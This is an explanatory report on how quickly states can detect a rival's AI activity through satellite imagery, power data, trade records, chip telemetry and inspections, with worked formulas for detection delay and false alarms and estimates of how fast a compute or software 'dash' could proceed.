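# How quickly can a rival's AI activity be detected? Satellites, power, trade data, chips and inspections compared

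## What is being watched, and where the delay comes from

Detection delay is the time between a change in a rival's AI effort and a finding, at a stated level of confidence, that the change happened. The change might be a new building full of chips, a large shipment of processors, or a decision to switch machines from answering customers' questions to building a more capable system. Satellites, electricity readings, customs records, data from the chips themselves, inspectors and informants each offer some chance of detecting it, but they differ widely in how long they take. The definition includes a confidence level because an analyst may suspect a change within a day but need another month before signing a report that asserts it.

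States want early warning because it reduces the harm a surprise can do. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of nuclear arms control for AI monitoring, that a system which catches a prohibited training run only after the rival has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Some proposals would also deter a sudden AI push by threatening to sabotage it, which requires detecting the push in time to act.

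Such a push, called a dash, is a deliberate, concentrated effort to reach a more dangerous AI capability within weeks or a few months. Breakout time is the shortest time in which the rival could reach a defined threshold with what it already has. If detection delay is longer than breakout time, the rival could finish the dash before it is detected.

### What an AI effort consists of

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the primary drivers of AI progress. Compute means the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, or the number of calculations used for a task. Data are the texts, images and other examples a system learns from, and algorithms are the methods, written as software, by which it learns. The result is a model, a very large set of numbers stored as a file, which turns an input such as a question into an output such as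 an answer.

The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity and remove their heat. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

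OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from about 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the company's chip fleet at that time, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.2 million. A single site in a rival country can be much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. The Huawei site therefore needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's fleet needs about 1.1. The two power figures may not cover the same equipment, but an analyst who knew only a site's electricity draw and guessed the chips wrong could still misjudge its compute by a factor of about two.

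People are the other scarce input. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for the number of researchers who matter to the leading edge of AI, though his estimates run from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. They work in offices that look like any others. Software and data are even harder to observe, and a finished model is only a file. Scher concludes that data centres and chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint, but some research needs very little compute. He cites an earlier study which found that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known method would reliably find every cluster of that size. Remote monitoring therefore mostly tracks large-scale compute, and it will miss progress that comes from ideas tested on small clusters.

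How chips are used matters as much as how many there are. Training adjusts a model to make it more capable. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers, such as a chatbot's replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a first stage of training, called pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which needs less compute and more human labour. According to the survey, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. An analyst who watches only for a very large pre-training run may therefore miss a rival's progress.

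The same chips can be used for research and training or for inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. A rival's installed stock is the AI chips it has in place and able to run, whatever work they do. A change of use is a switch of existing chips from one kind of work to another, such as from serving customers to training a new model. If 1.7 million H100-equivalents were split evenly, a complete change of use would roughly double the compute available for research without the rival buying any chips. It would involve no deliveries or construction, so the distinction between installed stock and change of use comes up with almost every means of monitoring.

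### Five steps between a change and a finding

Suppose a pipe starts to leak inside the wall of a house that the owner visits only on Saturdays. Water may run for three days before a stain, the first visible sign, appears on the plaster. If the stain appears on a Sunday, the owner won't see it for six days. The owner then sends a photograph to a plumber, who has no signal until the evening, so delivery of the data takes several hours. The plumber has other jobs and doesn't open the picture until Tuesday, which delays the analysis. Before breaking open the wall, the plumber runs a pressure test to rule out an overflowing bath upstairs, and this confirmation from a second source takes another day.

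To detect a change in a rival's AI effort, the change has to produce a sign, the sign has to be observed, the data has to be delivered and analysed, and the finding has to be confirmed. Each means of monitoring is slow at a different one of these five steps. A new data centre gives signs for years before it opens, while a change in how an existing one is used may give hardly any. The wait for a satellite image depends on the revisit interval, the time between two chances for a satellite system to image the same place, and on tasking, which means ordering a satellite to take a new image of a chosen place. Trade figures arrive slowly because an agency has to collect and publish them. Telemetry, the readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use that a chip reports about itself, can arrive within moments if the rival has agreed to share it. The time needed for analysis and confirmation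 depends on staff and on how serious the consequences of a mistaken accusation would be.

Disaster relief offers a precedent for splitting the delay this way. *Collection Management*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides the handling of remote-sensing data into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation (extracting meaning from an image) and dissemination. These stages start after someone has decided where to point the sensor and end when the product is sent out. A state watching a rival also has to count the time before there is anything to photograph and the time needed to rule out an innocent explanation.

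The Huawei site at Horinger shows how these steps work with public sources. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. In an image of 5 March 2026, Epoch AI's analysts saw cooling towers on Building 4 but no water vapour above them, and a crane still over the building, so they judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May they judged that it was, because coloured smears on some of the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning, and cars were parked at the front. Building 4 therefore came into full operation at some point within those 68 days. Building 5 was almost structurally complete on 12 May and operational on 18 August, 98 days later. Its opening raised the estimate for the whole site from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

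Those gaps partly reflect how few images a small public project works from (seven sharp ones, for this site), and a wealthy intelligence service would do better. The analysts also used paperwork to confirm what the images showed. For Building 2, a local government announced that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around 23 September 2026. The analysts took this to mean that the structure was complete, which fitted the August images, and then allowed three more months for installing servers. Their date for the start of operations, 22 December 2026, is a forecast based on the images and the filing, neither of which shows a running chip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues for the reverse order, using images to check the paperwork, because nobody can rely on permits and company publications alone.

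### The arithmetic of repeated looks

Most monitoring consists of looks repeated at intervals, and a short formula gives the delay to expect. Let T be the number of days between looks and p the probability that any one look reveals a change whose sign is already there. A change can happen at any moment between two looks, so the next look comes T/2 days later on average. That look may fail, because of cloud or an ambiguous reading. If the looks are independent of one another, the average number needed for one success is 1/p, which adds 1/p − 1 further intervals. The sum T/2 + T(1/p − 1) simplifies, and with a processing lag of L days for delivery, analysis and confirmation:

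mean detection delay = T(1/p − 1/2) + L

With a daily look and p = 0.5, the mean delay is 1.5 days plus L. With a look every five days, it is 7.5 days plus L. The formula counts from when the sign appears, so any lag between the change and the sign adds to the delay. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012), a paper on patrolling several regions for anomalies, gives a similar result, in which the expected delay equals the time between looks multiplied by the expected number of looks. The formula here gives a delay half an interval shorter because a change can fall partway between two looks.

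A government that wants to detect activity sooner should first find out which term adds most to the delay. If analysts have a two-week backlog (L = 14), taking images daily instead of every five days cuts the mean delay from 21.5 days to 15.5, a reduction of just over a quarter for five times as many images. If L = 1, the same change cuts the mean delay from 8.5 days to 2.5.

A mean is also a poor promise. The chance that n looks all miss the change is (1 − p)^n, and a state that wants 95% confidence of catching it must push that chance down to 0.05. Solving for n gives

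n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which at p = 0.5 comes to 4.3, so in practice five looks. At five-day intervals the fifth look falls between 20 and 25 days after the sign appears, about three times the mean. The penalty for poor looks grows quickly, as these figures (all before adding L) show:

| Chance p that one look succeeds | Mean delay, daily looks | Mean delay, looks every 5 days | Looks for 95% confidence | Longest wait for those looks at 5-day intervals |
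|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 days | 22.5 days | 14 | 70 days |
| 0.5 | 1.5 days | 7.5 days | 5 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 0.75 days | 3.75 days | 2 | 10 days |
| 0.95 | 0.55 days | 2.8 days | 1 | 5 days |

The formula's weak assumption is that each look is independent of the others. A week of cloud spoils several daily looks in a row, and if a sign is inherently ambiguous, the tenth image of it will be as ambiguous as the first. Both problems make real delays longer than the formula predicts.

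The analysis so far assumes that the sign lasts, but some signs, such as a convoy of lorries at a loading dock, are brief. If a sign lasts D days and D is shorter than the interval T, at most one look can fall within its life. The chance that one does is D/T, and the chance of catching the sign is pD/T. With a five-day interval and p = 0.5, a sign that lasts one day has a 10% chance of being detected. The other 90% of such signs are missed, and later analysis cannot recover them. A sign that lasts 20 days gets four looks and has a 94% chance of being detected.

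Astronomers who search for brief flashes in the sky have the same difficulty. *Theoretical Models of Optical Transients* (2017) uses a simple model of sky surveys to relate the chance of discovery to how long an event lasts and how often the telescope returns. It finds that fewer events are detected as their duration shrinks toward the interval between visits. The model also includes a penalty, set at three for illustration, because a convincing detection needs several data points. Similarly, if an analyst watching a data centre needs m successful looks before believing a change, the mean delay becomes T(m/p − 1/2) + L. With T = 5 and p = 0.5, three successes take 27.5 days on average and one takes 7.5, excluding L. A state could look more often to compensate, but with a fixed number of satellites it would then cover less ground.

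### The price of speed in false alarms

An analyst can detect a change sooner by accepting more false alarms. This tradeoff is central to the statistical theory of change detection, which Xie, Zou and colleagues survey in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). Their opening example is a stream of noisy readings whose average shifts after the 500th reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. A procedure called CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running total of the evidence for a shift. The total stays near zero before the change, climbs afterward, and triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 readings after the change. With the threshold at 1, it would come much sooner, but the procedure would also raise a false alarm at reading 112, before any change had occurred.

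A meter that takes 60 readings a second collects as many in one second as someone taking one a day collects in two months. This is the main reason an instrument at the site can detect activity sooner than a satellite camera, even when each of its readings is worse.

Xie and colleagues also show that when false alarms are rare, no procedure can have a mean delay much below |ln α| / D looks. Here α is the false-alarm rate, the share of checks that signal a change when none has occurred, and D (a different quantity from the duration above) measures how much the readings before the change differ from those after it. For bell-shaped noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, D equals δ²/2. At one false alarm per thousand looks, the minimum delay is about 14 looks for a shift of one standard deviation and about 55 for a shift half that size, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false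 alarms ten times rarer adds only about five looks for the larger shift. That is a negligible delay with a meter, but about a month for an analyst who gets one image a week.

The number of sites then multiplies whatever error remains:

expected false alarms = false-alarm rate × number of sites × number of looks

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centres in China in 2023, not all of which run AI. Checking each one daily for 30 days, with one false alarm per hundred checks, would produce about 190 false alarms. Checking every five days would produce 38. With daily checks, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about one in 19,000 to expect fewer than one false alarm in the month, which would be hard for a person inspecting fans by eye to achieve.

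Because real changes are rare, most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose that one of the 633 sites has changed and that a look catches it half the time. One round of looks yields on average half a true alarm and 6.3 false ones, so only about one alarm in fourteen is real. If the analyst acts only when two successive looks at a site both raise the alarm, about four alarms in five are real, but the chance of catching the true change in any pair of looks drops to a quarter. That improvement also assumes independent errors. If routine maintenance at a site looks like an expansion, it will look like one in both images. A different kind of source, such as a permit or an electricity record, is more useful than a second image, but it usually takes longer to obtain.

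The formulas also apply only to sites on the list. For a site that nobody has identified, p is zero and the delay has no end. Epoch AI finds its candidates through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and acknowledges that data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find. Each site added to the list also adds false alarms. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large training run, so a state that fears a covert effort may have to watch quite small sites despite the extra false alarms.

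How many false alarms are too many is partly a matter for politicians. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much remaining doubt each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

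### With and without the rival's consent

Unilateral monitoring, unlike cooperative monitoring, needs no consent from the watched state. It includes satellites, intercepted communications, informants and published trade figures. Scher notes that arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised each side to verify the other's compliance with its own "national technical means" and forbade interference with them.

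In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider only national intelligence possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. The devices and chip features would give a much closer view, but they still need substantial research before they could stop a determined state from getting round them. According to Scher and Thiergart, physical inspections could start at once if the rival allowed them.

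With the rival's consent, an instrument on site can cut T in the delay formula from days to seconds and bring p close to one. Unilateral methods depend on overhead passes and whatever leaks out. But cooperation adds other delays, from negotiation and installation before the first reading to disputes afterwards over what inspectors may see. Daley explains that such disputes are hard to avoid because the records that show whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit can also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its compute and which facilities serve its military.

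A state that decides on a dash may also withdraw. In nuclear non-proliferation, refusal to cooperate can count as presumptive evidence of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. If a meter stopped reporting, that would then be a sign of a violation with almost no delay, although an ordinary power cut looks the same for the first few hours.

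## How fast an AI dash could move

Whether a detection delay is short enough depends on how fast the rival can move. The four forms of dash are building new sites, acquiring more chips, switching existing chips to a new training run, and speeding up software research on the same chips. A real effort would probably mix them, but each form has its own pace and physical traces.

Building new sites is the slowest option, because crews must clear land, put up halls, and connect power and cooling before any chips can run. At the Huawei site in Horinger, 29 to 31 months passed between the start of land clearing and the full operation of Building 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on why training runs had stopped growing, lists construction time as one of two main limits, even for the richest companies. A rival starting from bare ground will therefore not finish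 within a few months, but one with an empty hall might, since Epoch AI's analysts allowed only three months for installing servers in Horinger's Building 2.

Acquiring chips involves shipments and, once the chips are running, higher electricity demand. How fast a rival can acquire them depends on how fast factories produce them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If a rival's installed stock grew at that rate, three months of deliveries would add about 26% to it. A state that had stockpiled chips could expand faster, and one under export controls might expand more slowly.

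Existing chips can be reassigned to a new training run. Colossus II, a supercomputer belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how many uses one site can have. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Musk said in April 2026 that the site was training seven models at once, while SpaceX's filings describe agreements to supply Anthropic, a competing AI developer, with computing from about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If SpaceX ended those agreements and used the chips for a run of its own, the change would happen in contracts and software. A government could also redirect machines beyond those of the leading developers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) argues that most AI compute is still used by others.

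AI systems can speed up software research by writing code and running experiments alongside human staff. Each better method they find gets more out of the same chips, so cameras would record no change. Analysts disagree about whether outsiders could detect the speedup at all.

### How long a training run takes

The most direct evidence on speed is the length of past training runs. Epoch AI keeps a list of them, from which these are some of the largest of their time, plus one smaller run for comparison:

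| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (operations) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

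From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute grew about seventeenfold, but runs still took about three months because developers used more and faster chips. EXAONE took longer than any of the others, though it used only about an eighth of GPT-4's compute. So a long run may only mean that the developer had few chips.

A large cluster can also repeat an old training run quickly. At the average rate of the Grok 3 run, matching GPT-4's training compute would take about five days. A rival with such a cluster could reach a level that the leaders passed years ago within a week, and only a run beyond the current frontier would need months. Once a government has defined the threshold it fears, it can estimate the breakout time from the rival's chip count.

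Epoch AI has also fitted a trend to 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), although in the table above nearly all the growth falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The trend should end at some point because chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who is already partway through a very long run. In Epoch AI's model of that tradeoff, runs longer than about 8.6 months are uneconomic (interval 6.1 to 14.2), and the trend would reach that limit around May 2027. This is an upper bound for a company trying to limit its costs, and a state in a hurry would choose a shorter run.

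Having the chips doesn't guarantee speed. Musk planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In November he was still asking for two or three more months, and his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs the models. The release date is also a poor guide to when training ended, because weeks or months often pass between the two, according to Epoch AI.

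### The stages after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward those that scored well. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains were coming from putting more compute into this stage. A rival could therefore dash by further training a model it already has, skipping the three months of pre-training.

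The detailed timings come from small projects. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained on at most 512 chips, lists about 23 days for pre-training, 20 hours for a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, seven days for mid-training and around ten days for post-training. Post-training took about a quarter of the 41 days but used under 2% of the chip-hours, so an analyst who looked only at the amount of compute would hardly notice it.

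The proportions can also be reversed. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapted existing models to Cantonese and used 1,697 chip-hours for the main reinforcement-learning stage, against 327 for all the earlier stages combined. For the larger of its two models, the main stage lasted 76.4 hours. Generating answers (inference) took nearly 87% of the time in a typical step, and a few very long answers accounted for most of that. If each step has to wait for its longest answer, adding chips will shorten the stage less than proportionally.

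For a model near the frontier, there is only a rough figure of around two months for the stages after base training. Musk said in May 2026 that xAI had finished the base training of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and had moved on to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 18 July, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), he was already comparing that model's successor with Grok 4.5, which observers believe was built on that base.

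### The final run is the small part

The training run that produces a released model comes after a long series of experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final run's share of that spending at three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took spending on research compute from the companies' pre-listing filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model needed, the speed and typical utilisation of the chips, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate of the same kind.

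| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Days needed if all of it had gone to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 35 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 45 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 82 |

The last column is the share multiplied by 365 days, assuming spending was even over the year. It suggests that a company could do a whole year's final runs in one to three months by stopping all its other research. The estimate is rough because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so shares of spending differ from shares of operations, and because a company may not be able to use all its chips in a single run. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the family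 that model belongs to, the share falls to 12.2%.

A rival still has to run experiments to learn what to put into the final run, but it can do them at an ordinary pace over a year or more, and only the last step needs to be fast. It may also be able to skip some of them. Denain and Wu note that a follower can learn from leaders' publications or train on their models' outputs, and should then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and they draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

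### A model of research that speeds itself up

A research speed-up has no single training run to time, so estimates of how fast a rival could go come from modelling. Davidson and Houlden's model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts on the day a developer first has AI that can fully automate AI research. They define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. Because the model holds compute constant, only the software half continues.

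The core of the model is a feedback loop. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they improve the software further:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α) and L = dS

In the equations, S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is the fixed compute for experiments, and a, b, c and d are constants. Three exponents do the work. λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's efforts, α is the weight of labour against compute, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. Substituting L into the first equation shows that each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. With p = λα and r = λα/β, the same factor is

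2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With p set at 0.5 for illustration, each doubling is about 6% shorter than the one before when r = 1.2, and about 9% longer when r = 0.8. Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling.

They ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range they chose. The initial speed-up of software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey in which five researchers gave an average of 5 times for AI progress as a whole. The value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting level, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of recent progress.

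| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% (needs software progress 6 times as fast) | about 40% (18 times) |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% (20 times) | about 10% (60 times) |

The speeds in brackets assume that software supplies half of progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone means six years of software progress. Under the assumed range, the initial speed-up exceeds 6 about 60% of the time, which by itself gives roughly the 60% in the table. It exceeds 18 only about 21% of the time, so around half of the 40% for four months depends on progress continuing to accelerate after the start. The ten-year figures also need a ceiling at least ten orders of magnitude away, and Davidson and Houlden call the ceiling their most uncertain estimate.

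### The case against a rapid software dash

In a 2025 critique that Forethought cites, Erdil and Barnett doubt that such an acceleration would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, that is about one year's worth of progress, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, the dash would stall well short of three years' worth, however fast it began.

The disagreement is largely about whether researchers' thinking can replace experiments. The equation for R has an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that a rival can always make up for scarce compute by adding labour. If the true elasticity is lower, adding labour soon stops helping. For example, a thousand researchers sharing the same chips would produce little more than a hundred researchers would. Researchers interviewed by the forecasting project AI 2027 thought that having ten times less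 compute would slow them by 40%, which suggests that labour can replace much of it. But they were judging a tenfold cut from conditions they knew, and the model assumes that the relationship holds for a 900-fold increase in labour.

Davidson and Houlden also leave out human delays, such as pauses for safety checks or legal review, which makes their estimates too fast. Their assumption of constant compute makes the estimates too slow, since a rival would probably keep adding chips. They say they have little confidence in the specific numbers. New methods may also require training a new model, and a four-month dash has room for only one 90-day run. They tested a version in which developers use part of their gains to shorten training runs, and the broad result held. All the probabilities apply only after research is fully automated, and the model doesn't predict when that will happen.

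### What METR measured in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now has some direct evidence on how far automation has got. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 110 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At the current rate, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold during a three-month dash.

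The doubling time of METR's AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

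It is less clear that progress on these tasks carries over to research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

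METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data to estimate how much AI speeds up a developer as a whole. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

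If software and compute each used to supply half of AI progress, and compute's contribution is unchanged, a doubling of overall progress means software is now advancing three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar figure of 2 to 3 times and infers that AI is multiplying researchers' labour roughly tenfold. A threefold speedup is near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for full automation, and half of what is needed to make three years' progress in one year. At that speed, a three-month dash with no new chips would yield about four and a half months of ordinary progress.

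Outsiders had little chance of seeing this acceleration as it happened. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Even with access, METR took until 5 November to publish its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

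### How long each form would take

The ranges below treat each form of dash separately, but a rival could build and buy first, as ordinary commercial growth, and then rush only the change of use.

| Form of dash | Likely length | What is measured | What is modelled or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building new sites | More than two years from bare ground; about three months from an empty hall | 29 to 31 months at one site, Horinger | Three months to install servers |
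| Acquiring more chips | Three to nine months | World additions of capacity double every nine months | Three months to install servers; a rival that keeps pace with the world |
| Turning existing chips to a new run | Five weeks to five months for a new model; days to two months for more reinforcement learning on an old one | 89 to 100 days for the frontier runs listed since 2023; 76 hours and about two months for later stages | Five weeks, from OpenAI's spending shares |
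| Speeding up software research | Four months to a year for three years' progress, if it happens at all | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, with compute still growing | 40% and 60% chances, and only after full automation |

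## Counting chips versus noticing a change in their use

TechNode (2026) reported in September that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plan to train models on them. Once the chips are running, foreign analysts may be able to estimate how many there are, but the estimate will not show whether DeepSeek is also using them for training.

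Epoch AI expects Huawei's next building at Horinger to hold about 76,000 chips of the same type as DeepSeek's and to add 37,000 H100-equivalents, or just under half an H100-equivalent per chip. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips come to nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as the whole Horinger site has now.

A rival's stock of installed chips grows through deliveries over months, so a count made in spring is still a fair guide in summer, and an analyst who knows roughly how fast the stock is growing can adjust it. Changing what the chips are used for may take only hours, because engineers just stop one program and load another. Yesterday's reading of how the chips are used can therefore be entirely wrong today, and no growth rate will correct it, so only frequent sensing has a chance of catching the switch.

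The switch is that quick only if the training software already works on those chips. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. But a rival can work through such problems beforehand on a small share of its chips, so a government can't rely on those problems for warning.

In their treaty proposals, Scher and Thiergart separate the goal of locating a state's AI chips from the goal of verifying that known chips are not being used for a large training run.

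### How long a given stock would take

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open research question how long a state would need for key AI activities, given what it starts with. For a training run of known size, a simple division gives the breakout time:

time = required operations / (chips × speed × share of peak achieved)

Speed is one chip's peak rate. The share of peak accounts for time chips lose waiting for data, for other chips or for repairs.

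The figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger comes from a study of satellite images, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI uses 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second for one H100. If the site runs at 40% of peak, it does about 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 18 days, and a run of 10^27 would take 180 days. Colossus II has about 14 times as much compute, so the same runs would take 1.3 and 13 days there.

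The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The table compares the round numbers with real runs.

| Size of run | Operations | Site like Horinger | Site 14 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 days | 6.5 hours |
| Round figure | 10^26 | 18 days | 1.3 days |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 63 days | 4.5 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 6.4 days |
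| Round figure | 10^27 | 180 days | 13 days |

Horinger could therefore match the largest known run in about three months if it did nothing else. Passing the frontier would take longer, but how much longer is hard to say. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a frontier run a year after Grok 4 would take 2.5 × 10^27 operations, or 451 days of work for Horinger and 32 for Colossus II. Yet in mid-2026 Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of, either because developers had stopped making their runs bigger or because they had stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate them.

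The 40% is an assumption, and halving it doubles every time in the table. Grok 3's training run can be used as a rough check. Colossus I, the older of the two Colossus sites, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents from September 2024 until February 2025, when Epoch AI records 200,000. If xAI used 100,000 throughout the 90-day run, they averaged about 23% of their eight-bit peak. At that rate, Horinger would need about a month for 10^26 operations.

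Huawei's chips may achieve a smaller share of their peak performance than Nvidia's. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects training on them to cost more. The extra cost isn't prohibitive for every task. A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware, though pre-training is more demanding. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has pre-trained a model of that size on clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the newsletter China AI Dispatch interprets the company's wording as suggesting that the chips are Chinese. A government that wants warning should still assume that a rival's chips achieve a high share of their peak performance, because underestimating their efficiency makes the breakout time look longer than it is.

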